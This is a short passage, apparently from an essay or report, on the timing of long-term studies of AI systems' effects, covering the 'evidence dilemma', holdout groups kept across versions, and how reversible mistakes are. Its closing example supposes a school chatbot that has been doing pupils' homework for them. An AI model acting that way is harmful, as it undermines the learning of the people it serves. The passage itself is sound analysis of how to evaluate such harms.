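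Of the objections to long studies, delay affects developers and governments most directly. By the time a one-year study ends, the company may have replaced the system several times. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. Researchers can partly address this by keeping the same holdout group through successive versions. They can then measure the effect of having the service at all, which remains relevant after any one version is replaced.

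How long to wait should also depend on how easily the company can reverse a mistake. OpenAI was able to withdraw its update to GPT-4o within days. If a school learns from the final exam that its chatbot has been doing pupils' homework for them, it can switch the chatbot off that afternoon, but the pupils will still have to learn the mathematics they missed.
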